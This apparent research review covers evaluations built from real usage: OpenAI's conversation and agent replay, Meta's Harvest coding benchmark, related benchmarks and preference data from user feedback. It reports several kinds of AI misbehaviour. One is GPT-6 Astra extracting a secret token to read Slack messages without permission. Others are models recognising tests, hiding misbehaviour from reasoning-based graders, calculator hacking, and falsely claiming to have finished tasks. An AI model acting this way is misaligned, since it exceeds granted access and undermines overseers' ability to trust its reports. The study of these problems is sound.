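Removing personal details from conversations (de-identification) may also cause errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that replay showed a rise in fabricated facts, but the company suspected that de-identification had caused some false alarms. For example, a grader might mistake a name or number altered during de-identification for one the model made up.

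### Whether the model recognises a replay as a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Replaying past conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, because real users wrote the messages it responds to.

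To test this, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. Another model read the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written before answering and looked for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Material | Labelled as an evaluation | Reasoning contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
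| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional evaluations ranged from SWE-bench and competition mathematics to scenarios designed to elicit deception. The detector mostly identified them by format, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py". When it misclassified real conversations as evaluations, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

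Replayed and real conversations could still be distinguishable even if the percentages are similar, because a detector that looks for exam questions will find about as many in either set. A stricter test is to show a judge a real and a replayed continuation of the same conversation and ask which is real. OpenAI did this for agents, whose tool calls are much harder to replay than chat.

### Replaying agents that use tools

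Suppose the shop replays the refund request with a new agent, which correctly requests a refund of $54. The trace contains only the payment service's response to a request for $48, and the replay can't use the live service, so the response to the new request has to come from somewhere else. A coding agent can make hundreds of such calls in one turn.

OpenAI's answer is to have another model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 traces from its own employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 took over at the final user message, and GPT-5.4 supplied the tool results. The researchers gave this simulator four aids:

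- **The original trace.** If the new agent repeats a recorded call, the simulator can return the recorded result, and for a similar call it can adapt one. It can also reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. These matter because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. This aid becomes less useful as the new agent departs from the original path.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator has a copy of the project in an isolated container, including files that the developer had not yet added to version control. If a command needs nothing from outside, the simulator can run it and return the actual result.
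- **A database of past tool calls and results.** Examples from other conversations show what each tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a service would probably have returned without changing anything in it.

A GPT-5.4 judge then received the shared opening and two continuations, one real and one replayed, and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it wrongly picked the replayed continuation 11.6 percent of the time. With all four, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits appeared to add up.

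This shows that the replays look real to GPT-5.4, but not that they are accurate. If the shop's simulator returned a plausible but wrong delivery charge, the judge might not detect the error, and the agent would refund the wrong amount. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions against each other, using the same model for both. A different judge might have detected signs of simulation that this one missed.

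Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traces gives more useful evidence, because it measures what the forecast is meant to predict, the rates of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI reports that these rates were just about within the margin of error of those in the original runs. But the traces came only from employees' runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so the result may not carry over to customers' agents or to tools such as payment services.

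OpenAI has used agent replay for several releases. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found severe misbehaviour in 0.01 percent of replayed runs for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.6 card, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, and its monitoring of employees' real use found an increase of similar size. This is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast changes in agents' behaviour. However, the judge was better at spotting these replays, and mistook the replayed run for the real one only 42 percent of the time.

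For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 Codex tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Graders flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at this level of severity or above, a fall of 53 percent. If the flags are independent, sampling error alone puts the true fall between about 30 and 69 percent. In one task, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

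Two other findings in the card make this fall harder to interpret. The graders rely on the model's written reasoning, where Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour, so some of the fall may be due to misbehaviour the graders missed. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of its replayed runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Replay is now less effective at concealing the test than it was with GPT-5.2.

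OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the check can't rule out awareness that didn't appear there.

### Failures too rare to appear

Like any random sample, a replay can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of 1 million is

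1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent. The sample would have to contain about 30 million conversations to raise this to 95 percent. Yet on a service with 100 million conversations a day, such a failure would happen about ten times a day.

OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, which is enough for only a rough estimate of the true rate.

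Finding a new kind of failure takes more cases, because the audit has to identify it. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed the audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. To be confident of getting ten cases, they needed a true rate of about one in 35,000, which would produce 20 on average. They did not test whether ten cases are enough for the audit to detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

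They suggest that later versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, always among the riskiest 1 percent. Within that group, the rate is one in 100,000, so replaying 1 million of these conversations would produce about ten failures. Multiplying the group's rate by 0.01 gives the overall rate. But this works only if the developer already knows which conversations are risky, and the estimate would miss any failures in the other 99 percent.

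A larger sample also doesn't help when the old conversations never gave the model a chance to fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company tested a model for long-running tasks with its own staff. The model failed in ways that the pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations from those failures. Replay would have the same problem if the older traces contained only short tasks. OpenAI therefore still relies on deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, alongside replay.

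### A public substitute for outside auditors

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's study because the conversations are private, but they can instead use WildChat, a public collection of about 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. Their estimates of how often the models would misbehave differed from real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. An auditor could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to detect a 40 percent rise like the one OpenAI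 forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Ninety-five percent of the estimates were off by a factor of about 11 or less. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real-world rate, although the WildChat conversations are older than that model. So a problem can show up in replay even if nothing like it happened in the original conversations.

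A model's full reasoning helps a grader decide whether the model was being deceptive, but auditors outside the company usually can't see it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can't see the model's doubts in a confident answer.

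Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.973). It isn't clear what this agreement means, because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists largely of everyday requests. Both scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or refusing the wrong requests. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

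Sheahan and Carroll report that estimates from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour as a whole, so the two numbers probably come from different calculations. However, a separate score designed for rare events also showed a significant gap. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample contain no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consist only of a greeting. Outsiders would need public traces of long tasks, with tool calls and results, to audit agents in the same way.

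## Meta's conversion of developer sessions into coding benchmarks

Meta builds evaluation cases from its developers' sessions with a coding agent. A session is one conversation between a developer and the agent, including the agent's tool calls. Replaying a session shows what a new model would do next, but not whether its finished code would work, so Meta grades the code by running automated tests from its own codebase.

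Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *ProdCodeBench*. They have since revised the work and now call the automatic pipeline REAP and the resulting benchmark Harvest. Five leading models solved between 42.9 and 58.2 percent of Harvest's 132 tasks.

### From a developer's prompt to a test

Suppose the invented shop applied this pipeline to its own code. A developer types "refunds for damaged stuff are missing the delivery charge, pls fix". The agent edits the refund function, a colleague approves the edit, and it becomes part of the shop's code.

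The pipeline first has to link the prompt to the code change. Meta's code editor records every keystroke and tracks which AI-written text the developer kept in the final change. The pipeline accepts only sessions with a single prompt and drops any change that came from more than one conversation. The benchmark then uses the developer's prompt verbatim.

The prompt must then pass three filters. The first removes requests that mention the finished change, such as "address the CI failure on diff D123", because the agent could look up the solution. The second uses a model to remove requests whose results can't be checked with tests, such as edits to documentation or to the look of a page. It keeps bug fixes, new features and refactoring. The third removes standard messages generated by software, such as a request to summarise the conversation. The refund prompt passes all three.

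The agent must then start from code that lacks the fix. Restoring an old version of the code rarely works at Meta, where many projects share one very large repository. Search tools and build systems follow the latest version of the code, and old compilers expire after 30 to 365 days. The pipeline takes the current code and reverses only the fix. If later edits conflict with the reversal, it drops the task.

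Running every test in the repository would cost too much, so a search system proposes tests that are probably connected with the change. It leaves out tests that are disabled, already failing or known to be unreliable. An agent then reads the change and searches the code to confirm that the change could affect each test. Finally, the pipeline runs the remaining tests several times, with and without the change. For the refund fix, the results might be:

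| Test | Without the change | With the change | Use in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cracked kettle earns a $54 refund | Fails | Passes | Shows whether the agent fixed the fault |
| An unwanted kettle earns a $48 refund | Passes | Passes | Shows whether the agent broke anything else |
| The payment service answers within a second | Varies | Varies | None |

The first kind of test is called fail-to-pass and the second is called pass-to-pass. An agent that does nothing will pass every pass-to-pass test. In the first version of the benchmark, about 25 percent of tasks had only pass-to-pass tests, so Meta left those tasks out when it compared models. It also ran the benchmark without editing any code and confirmed that the score was zero. The current pipeline adds warm-up runs so that a temporary fault in the test system isn't mistaken for a failing test.

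A leak that is harder to close arises if the agent has a tool that lists recent local changes. The agent may find the reversal there and could then undo it to get the solution.

### What 132 tasks can measure

Meta selected 132 tasks from tens of thousands of code changes, a yield of roughly 1 percent or less. It does not report counts for the steps in between. Hack, a programming language that Meta developed, accounts for the largest share of the tasks. The first version of the benchmark covered seven languages.

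Meta runs each model three times, which reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of tasks. With 132 tasks, a score of 58.2 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the best of the five models from the worst, but not to rank models with similar scores.

The benchmark can also compare harnesses. On the first version, Claude Opus 4.6 clearly beat GPT-5.1 Codex when both had a basic set of tools. With about three times as many tools, including better code navigation, both models improved and the gap shrank. Files developers had written about local coding conventions also helped agents on the basic harness. Models that checked their work more often also solved more tasks. But Jha and colleagues compared only four models, three of them versions of Claude, so this is weak evidence that checking caused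 the better scores.

### Meta's case against the alternatives

Meta could instead run an A/B test, giving two versions of an agent to different groups of developers and comparing the results. Jha and colleagues object that this takes weeks, uses a lot of engineers' time and may give some developers a worse tool. It is slow largely because it needs so many sessions. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 60 to 62 percent takes about 9,300 sessions on each version (for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level).

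Harvest is faster partly because it is less precise. Running two agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more efficient, but if their results differ on 20 percent of the 132 tasks, one run per agent can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more. A team could use such a benchmark to reject a bad candidate within hours, but would still need live traffic to detect a small improvement.

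Another alternative is shadow deployment, in which the new agent works on live requests but developers never see its output. Jha and colleagues object that the results are hard to reproduce, because both the model's output and the surrounding systems vary. A benchmark removes only the variation in the surrounding systems, and only if all the agents run on the same snapshot of the code.

Other evidence also supports Meta's objections to public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this checked subset of SWE-bench is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its tasks or solutions in training. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed and, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), traced 59.4 percent of the failures to faulty tests. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench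 Pro, but later reported that the best score on that benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Part of that rise presumably reflects better models.

Public benchmarks also contain a different mix of work. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with the requests that one organisation's employees made to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The distance between two collections is 0 when they have the same mix of tasks and 1 when they have nothing in common. SWE-bench was 0.64 away from a later set of requests, while a benchmark built from the employees' earlier sessions was 0.12 away. These figures describe one workplace, but they support Meta's view that a company should test agents on its own work.

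### What the filters leave out

A benchmark made from real sessions can still misrepresent them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to record and publish them. The most common specific request, at 18.2 percent of prompts, was for help understanding existing code, which produces no code to test. In 25 percent of sessions, the developer wrote all of the final saved code. In sessions with Claude Code, users corrected or interrupted the agent after about half of their prompts. These developers are early adopters, so the proportions may differ at Meta, but Harvest excludes all such sessions by design.

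The filters also select for successful sessions. A task enters Harvest only if the developer sent one prompt and a colleague approved the resulting change, so the test set excludes requests that the agent failed to understand or that the developer gave up on. The solve rate on Harvest therefore doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds in daily use. A regression set built from failures has the opposite bias.

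In the first version of the benchmark, AI had written every character of the change in about 65 percent of the tasks that passed the quality filters. Jha and colleagues describe these tasks as checks of self-consistency, because a model may only be repeating what it or a related model did before. These tasks might therefore favour the family of models behind Meta's assistant.

Among requests that can be checked with tests, the filter that matches tests to changes keeps about 84 percent of those for new features but only about 60 percent of those to remove unused code, because deleting code rarely makes a failing test pass.

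Lv and colleagues tried to limit this kind of distortion. Before applying the strictest filters, they chose candidates to match the mix of all cleaned sessions, so that those filters could not change the mix they were aiming for. They made 281 tasks from 76,155 sessions in which the agent had tools. The final set stayed close to the original sessions in type of task and in the numbers of user messages, available tools and tool calls. This doesn't show that the tasks are as difficult as the original sessions, and the researchers still had to drop work that depended on private services or matters of taste. The best of 14 models solved 65.8 percent of the tasks.

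Meta accepts only single-prompt sessions, which avoids cutting a request off from the messages that followed it. But a prompt can depend on things outside the conversation. Meta's developers use internal abbreviations, such as "GK" for a system that switches features on and off, and refer to earlier changes by number. They may also have unsaved work on their own machines, which the pipeline doesn't yet restore. If the shop's developer had asked the agent to "do it the same way as exchanges", and the new exchange code existed only on their computer, every agent tested on that request would lack the example it needed.

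### A whole piece of work as one task

SessionFarmer, a pipeline from ShanghaiTech University and ByteDance, can build a task from several prompts or even several sessions. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call the source of each task a work episode, meaning all the conversation and code changes that served one goal. They used an earlier release of SWE-chat to build CropChat, a public benchmark of 242 tasks. In 87.6 percent of the tasks across CropChat and a private companion set, the requirements depended on something the developer said after the first message.

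SWE-chat links each saved version of the code to every session that was open at the time, even if the session was unrelated to the code. SessionFarmer therefore groups versions that share a session and were saved within 24 hours of each other. A model then reads each session and must identify the messages or edits that led to the change. The session counts only if three separate readings agree. In two further readings, the model divides each group into episodes, and SessionFarmer keeps only the episodes that have the same start and end in both.

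| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Recorded sessions | 5,851 |
| Sessions with a suitable licence, a reachable repository and a readable transcript | 3,805 |
| Groups of neighbouring code versions | 2,708 |
| Groups after removal of unrelated sessions | 1,367 |
| Episodes on which both readings agreed | 356 |
| Episodes of suitable size, without duplicates | 338 |
| Episodes with a working offline copy of the software | 337 |
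| Tasks with an accepted description and quality criteria | 275 |
| Tasks with accepted tests | 242 |

The largest loss was at the fifth stage, where 863 groups contained no suitable episode. SessionFarmer later discarded 34 tasks because the developer's own code failed its quality check, so the benchmark also leaves out some of the untidy work in real projects.

A model turns each episode into one complete description, with every requirement linked to the messages that support it. The researchers tested how much context this takes by giving the model different parts of the record. For work that spanned several sessions, the description covered 26 percent of the requirements with only the first message, 54 percent with the first session and 75 percent with the full record. For single-session work, coverage rose from 49 percent with the first message to 78 percent with the full session. The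 prompts in Meta's single-prompt sessions may be more complete than these first messages, because SessionFarmer accepts only changes of more than 100 lines, and larger jobs probably need more discussion.

The drawback is that the agent no longer sees what a developer typed. The average CropChat description has 374 words, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can follow a detailed specification, while Harvest tests whether it can interpret terse requests such as "pls fix".

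SessionFarmer also writes tests, because 57.9 percent of the developers' changes in CropChat touched no test files. To check these tests, a model makes faulty copies of the solution, each breaking one requirement, and the tests must reject every copy. The first drafts missed 20.7 percent of the faulty copies. Another agent then attempts the task without seeing the solution, which helps reveal tests that reject correct work because it differs from the original.

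Lu and colleagues examined two models. For one of them, on 30 tasks where these checks led to changes, the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected fell from 68 to 34 percent, but the share of wrong solutions that the tests accepted rose from 8 to 24 percent. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which solutions were correct, so these figures include its errors. Tests that reject valid alternatives could also lower scores on Harvest.

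The best combination of model and harness, Kimi K3 in Codex, solved 39.3 percent of CropChat tasks. The researchers ran each combination three times, and in 22.8 percent of cases a combination passed a task in some runs and failed it in others.

### Simulating the developer's later messages

A benchmark that instead keeps the whole conversation has the same problem as replay, because the developer's recorded messages respond to the old agent. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a different team at Meta, uses a model to play the developer. For each task, this simulated user has a list of what the developer wanted and when they spoke up. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either sends a message or stays silent. If the shop's developer had complained that the old agent forgot exchanges, the simulated user would complain only if the new agent forgot them too.

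The team made 109 tasks from 11,260 sessions in open collections, including SWE-chat. The strongest of seven models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 63 percent of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections. The weakest, MiniMax-2.7, succeeded in 40 percent and needed an average of 2.17 corrections. Harvest can't measure how much effort an agent requires from its user.

People who compared real and simulated conversations picked the simulated one as real 46 percent of the time, which is close to chance. But the simulated user expressed only about 71 to 74 percent of the original requests, weighted by how fully it covered each one. Wu and colleagues found that this share varied little between models, so the missing requests probably don't distort the ranking much.

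*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) used a similar method on 89 recorded sessions and also let 16 people replay their own sessions. Fourteen of them changed how they ranked the models. A general ranking may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model suits a particular developer.

### Keeping training sessions out of the test

Meta designed its test labels to also serve as rewards, although a few hundred tasks are too few for training. Other companies, such as Cursor, do train on their users' sessions. A team that uses the same collection for training and testing has to guard against leakage, and removing duplicate prompts isn't enough to prevent it.

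Suppose the refund session took place on 3 March. On 5 March, another of the shop's developers asks an agent to apply the same rule to exchanges. The agent opens the refund function, so the second trace contains the solution to the first task. If a random split puts the first session in the test set and the second in the training set, the model trains on the answer to a test case, even though the two prompts have little in common.

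The remedy is to split the sessions by repository, user and date:

- **Repository.** All sessions on the refund code go into the same set, so no training trace contains the solution to a test task.
- **User.** All sessions from one developer stay together. This matters because a job may continue in a new session, as it did in about 14 percent of SessionFarmer's tasks.
- **Date.** Every training session comes before every test session. The session of 5 March then can't be used to train a model that faces the task of 3 March.

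Applying all three rules leaves much less usable data. Suppose a team has 1,000 sessions and reserves 20 percent of its repositories, 20 percent of its users and the latest 20 percent of the period for testing. If the three splits are independent, only 0.2³ of the sessions, or eight, qualify for the test set. The training set gets 0.8³, or 512, and the team has to discard the other 480.

The team may therefore have to decide which kind of leakage matters most. If the agent will work on the same code next month, knowing that code is a legitimate advantage, and it may be enough to split the sessions by date and keep related ones together. If the team wants to know how the agent will handle unfamiliar code, it has to hold out whole repositories. Meta can't do that when its projects share one repository, so it would have to hold out whole projects.

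Meta regularly replaces old tasks with ones created after the models' training cutoffs. This helps, but new code often copies old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 repositories created around or after their training cutoffs and found strong signs of memorisation in 68 to 82 of the repositories, depending on the model. Chance alone would produce about 29 such results at the significance level it used, so the real number is probably smaller.

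A team can also look for leakage directly. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test that reveals a problem to a model a little at a time while withholding the code. If the model can already name the right file or reproduce the fix, it has probably seen the task before.

Data can also leak between benchmarks. CropChat and SWE-Together both start from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, apparently the same ones, so a model trained on CropChat could have an unfair advantage on SWE-Together.

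Meta keeps Harvest private, which protects it from this kind of reuse but prevents outsiders from checking the tasks, tests or scores. The published checks on the first version were small, and two of the researchers ran them. They agreed in 29 of 30 cases with the model that selected testable prompts, and in 12 of 15 with the model that matched tests to changes. The second result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 55 to 93 percent.

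SessionFarmer's private benchmark, made from a company's internal code, had a stronger check. Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed 28 of its 56 tasks, with two engineers reviewing each task, and they accepted the episode's boundaries in 94.6 percent of the reviews. Outsiders can't repeat that review either, but they can examine CropChat, which uses the same method on public code.

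## Preference pairs from support staff and from users' reactions

Besides measuring an agent with regression tests and benchmarks, developers can train it on preference pairs to improve it. A trace usually contains only one of the two responses needed for a pair. Airbnb gets both because its system drafts two replies to a customer and the support worker handling the case chooses between them.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and a pilot. The "agent" in the title is the human support worker, who answers the customer. The AI looks up Airbnb's policies, guides and past cases and drafts replies for the worker.

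### Comparing two drafts during a live case

If the invented shop worked this way, a support worker handling the kettle complaint might see one draft that offered $48 and another that offered $54, in random order. The worker would then:

1. choose the better draft and mark it as slightly better, better or significantly better;
2. record whether they will use it, and why;
3. rate the relevance of the documents that the AI drew on;
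4. add anything the AI should have found, such as the rule on delivery charges.

The choice between drafts trains the model that writes replies, and the judgements about documents train the search and ranking models. Training the search and ranking models matters because even a good reply model can't apply a policy that the search didn't find.

A human reviewer and a language model then compare these annotations with the reply the customer received. They look for contradictions, such as when a worker preferred one draft but sent the other, or quoted a refund amount without listing its source. This check catches careless annotation, but it misses honest errors, such as when a worker mistakenly believes that the shop never refunds delivery.

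An automatic filter then removes examples that conflict with the worker's reply or don't follow the system's instructions. It discarded 14.3 percent of the examples for search and ranking and 34.5 percent of those for the writing model. Filtering the same batch of annotations raised the share of relevant documents that the search found from 67.0 to 70.8 percent, but didn't significantly change the helpfulness or correctness of the replies.

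Airbnb retrains the models weekly on a mix of old and new annotations, tests them and redeploys them. Under its previous process, in which annotators worked through past conversations in spreadsheets, an update took three months. Models trained only on new annotations ranked documents less accurately, even for recent cases.

### What the pilot found

The pilot involved 40 support workers on a messaging service where customers expect an answer within hours. Each annotated about 11 cases a day, and together they annotated more than 5,000. At that pace, the group would finish 5,000 cases in less than 12 working days, so the pilot gives little evidence about fatigue, which Zhao and colleagues name as a risk.

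| Measure | Original models | Trained on spreadsheet annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between the sources cited by the model and by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
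| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The live annotations gave the best result on every measure, but the spreadsheet annotations alone produced 41 to 70 percent of each improvement. The test cases also came from the live system, which favours models trained on live annotations.

In direct comparisons, people preferred the new system's reply 60.1 percent of the time and the old system's 33.3 percent. But a draft can be clearly better than another and still not be good enough to send, and support workers adopted the new system's drafts only 4.5 percent more often.

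Stronger models gained less from training on the live annotations. The helpfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.379 to 0.606, while that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 0.632 to 0.644. A company that already uses a leading model would probably see a gain closer to the smaller one.

Zhao and colleagues also report that live annotation is more reliable than annotation in spreadsheets. Workers' preferences were consistent with their replies in 83.2 percent of live cases and 63.5 percent of spreadsheet cases. But the figure was only about 67 percent in a later experiment with the same tool and about 2,000 cases, so this advantage is uncertain. The advantage for document relevance was much more stable, with figures over 90 percent in both live experiments.

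The later experiment compared annotating during a case with annotating afterwards. The delay made little difference to the first three annotation steps, but agreement on missing documents fell from 76.5 to 63.9 percent. Workers on a live chat service could therefore note missing documents during the chat and complete the other steps after it ends.

The median times for the four steps add up to about 6 minutes per case, but the mean times add up to almost 16 because a few cases took very long. At 11 cases a day, that is roughly one to three hours. Some of that time was probably spent on other work, since Zhao and colleagues report that annotators stayed about as productive as their coworkers.

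### From choices to rewards

Training needs a way to turn these choices into numbers. The standard model gives each response a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the $54 draft has a reward of 2.0 and the $48 draft has 0.6. The gap is 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so under the model, workers would choose the $54 draft about four times out of five. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change this probability, because it depends only on the gap.

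Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the worker's choice. The penalty is 0.22 if the worker chose the $54 draft and 1.62 if the worker chose the $48 draft. In the second case, training pulls the two rewards closer together. Surprising choices therefore have the most influence, even when they are mistakes.

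The formula also doesn't separate disagreement from error. A gap of 1.4 could mean that 80 percent of workers prefer the $54 draft, or that all of them prefer it but one in five clicks the wrong button.

Airbnb trains its writing model directly on the pairs using ORPO, which replaces the separate reward with the model's own odds of producing each draft. Airbnb also trained a reward model on experts' preferences, which supplies part of the helpfulness score in the table above. That score therefore partly measures how closely a reply resembles those that experts like.

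When Zhao and colleagues trained only on clear preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the accuracy of the cited sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they also required that the worker had adopted the draft, helpfulness rose only to 0.718, but source accuracy improved to 0.137. A worker may prefer a draft for its tone, but is less likely to send it if it relies on the wrong policy.

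### Complaints in the next message

Companies whose AI answers customers directly have no support worker to ask, and few users rate its answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many more give implicit feedback in their next message, as the kettle customer did by objecting that the order cost $54.

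Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two public collections: WildChat, which the replay experiments also used, and LMSYS, which comes from a website where people compare models. They labelled each message after the first as praise, complaint or neither. Complaints included rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for missing information.

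Of the 34 WildChat conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, 30 contained feedback in the user's second message. To find feedback on a larger scale, they gave GPT-4o-mini instructions and examples. On whole conversations, it found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61 percent of its detections were right. In a separate test of distinguishing praise from complaints, only 30 percent of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints.

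A better detector would help, but the text itself may contain little evidence of how the user feels. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detectors against users' own reports of dissatisfaction. Users were dissatisfied in 17.8 percent of cases, so a detector that flagged users at random would be right 17.8 percent of the time. The best detectors raised this figure, averaged over different thresholds, by up to 15 percentage points, to about 33 percent.

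Praise is also a risky signal. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from users trying to get around a model's safety rules, who praised the model when it complied. Rewarding every response that drew praise would teach a model to comply with such requests.

The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They took requests whose answers had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or with the old answer and the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 new answers of each kind, and on 20,000 answers to random requests for comparison. These are the results with WildChat data:

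| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Answers to requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers to the same requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions that researchers wrote. WildBench uses real requests, which are harder and on average about five times as long. Using the complaints gave the highest scores on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it scored lower than ignoring them did, and Vicuna scored below its starting point. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again lowered WildBench scores, and it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench. Much of Mistral's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger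 model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that targeted corrections may help only with easier questions. Their other explanation is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. The second explanation fits their training method, which taught the models to give the corrected answer to the original request, before anyone had complained.

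For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. A model trained on the corrected answer learns to offer vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a model check complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9 percent as applying to everyone who might make the same request.

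Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless think complaints are a strong signal and that automatic judges overlook their value. They discarded the personal complaints and had two models revise 1,000 answers with and without the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the complaint and 70 percent without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53 percent with the complaint and 26 percent without.

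They then looked at cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. A stronger Gemini model compared the two revisions and preferred the fixed one in only 34 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54 percent of Qwen's. Judges tended to reward better style. They also did worse on problems that a model could not fix without help, presumably because a model that misses an error when revising an answer also misses it when judging.

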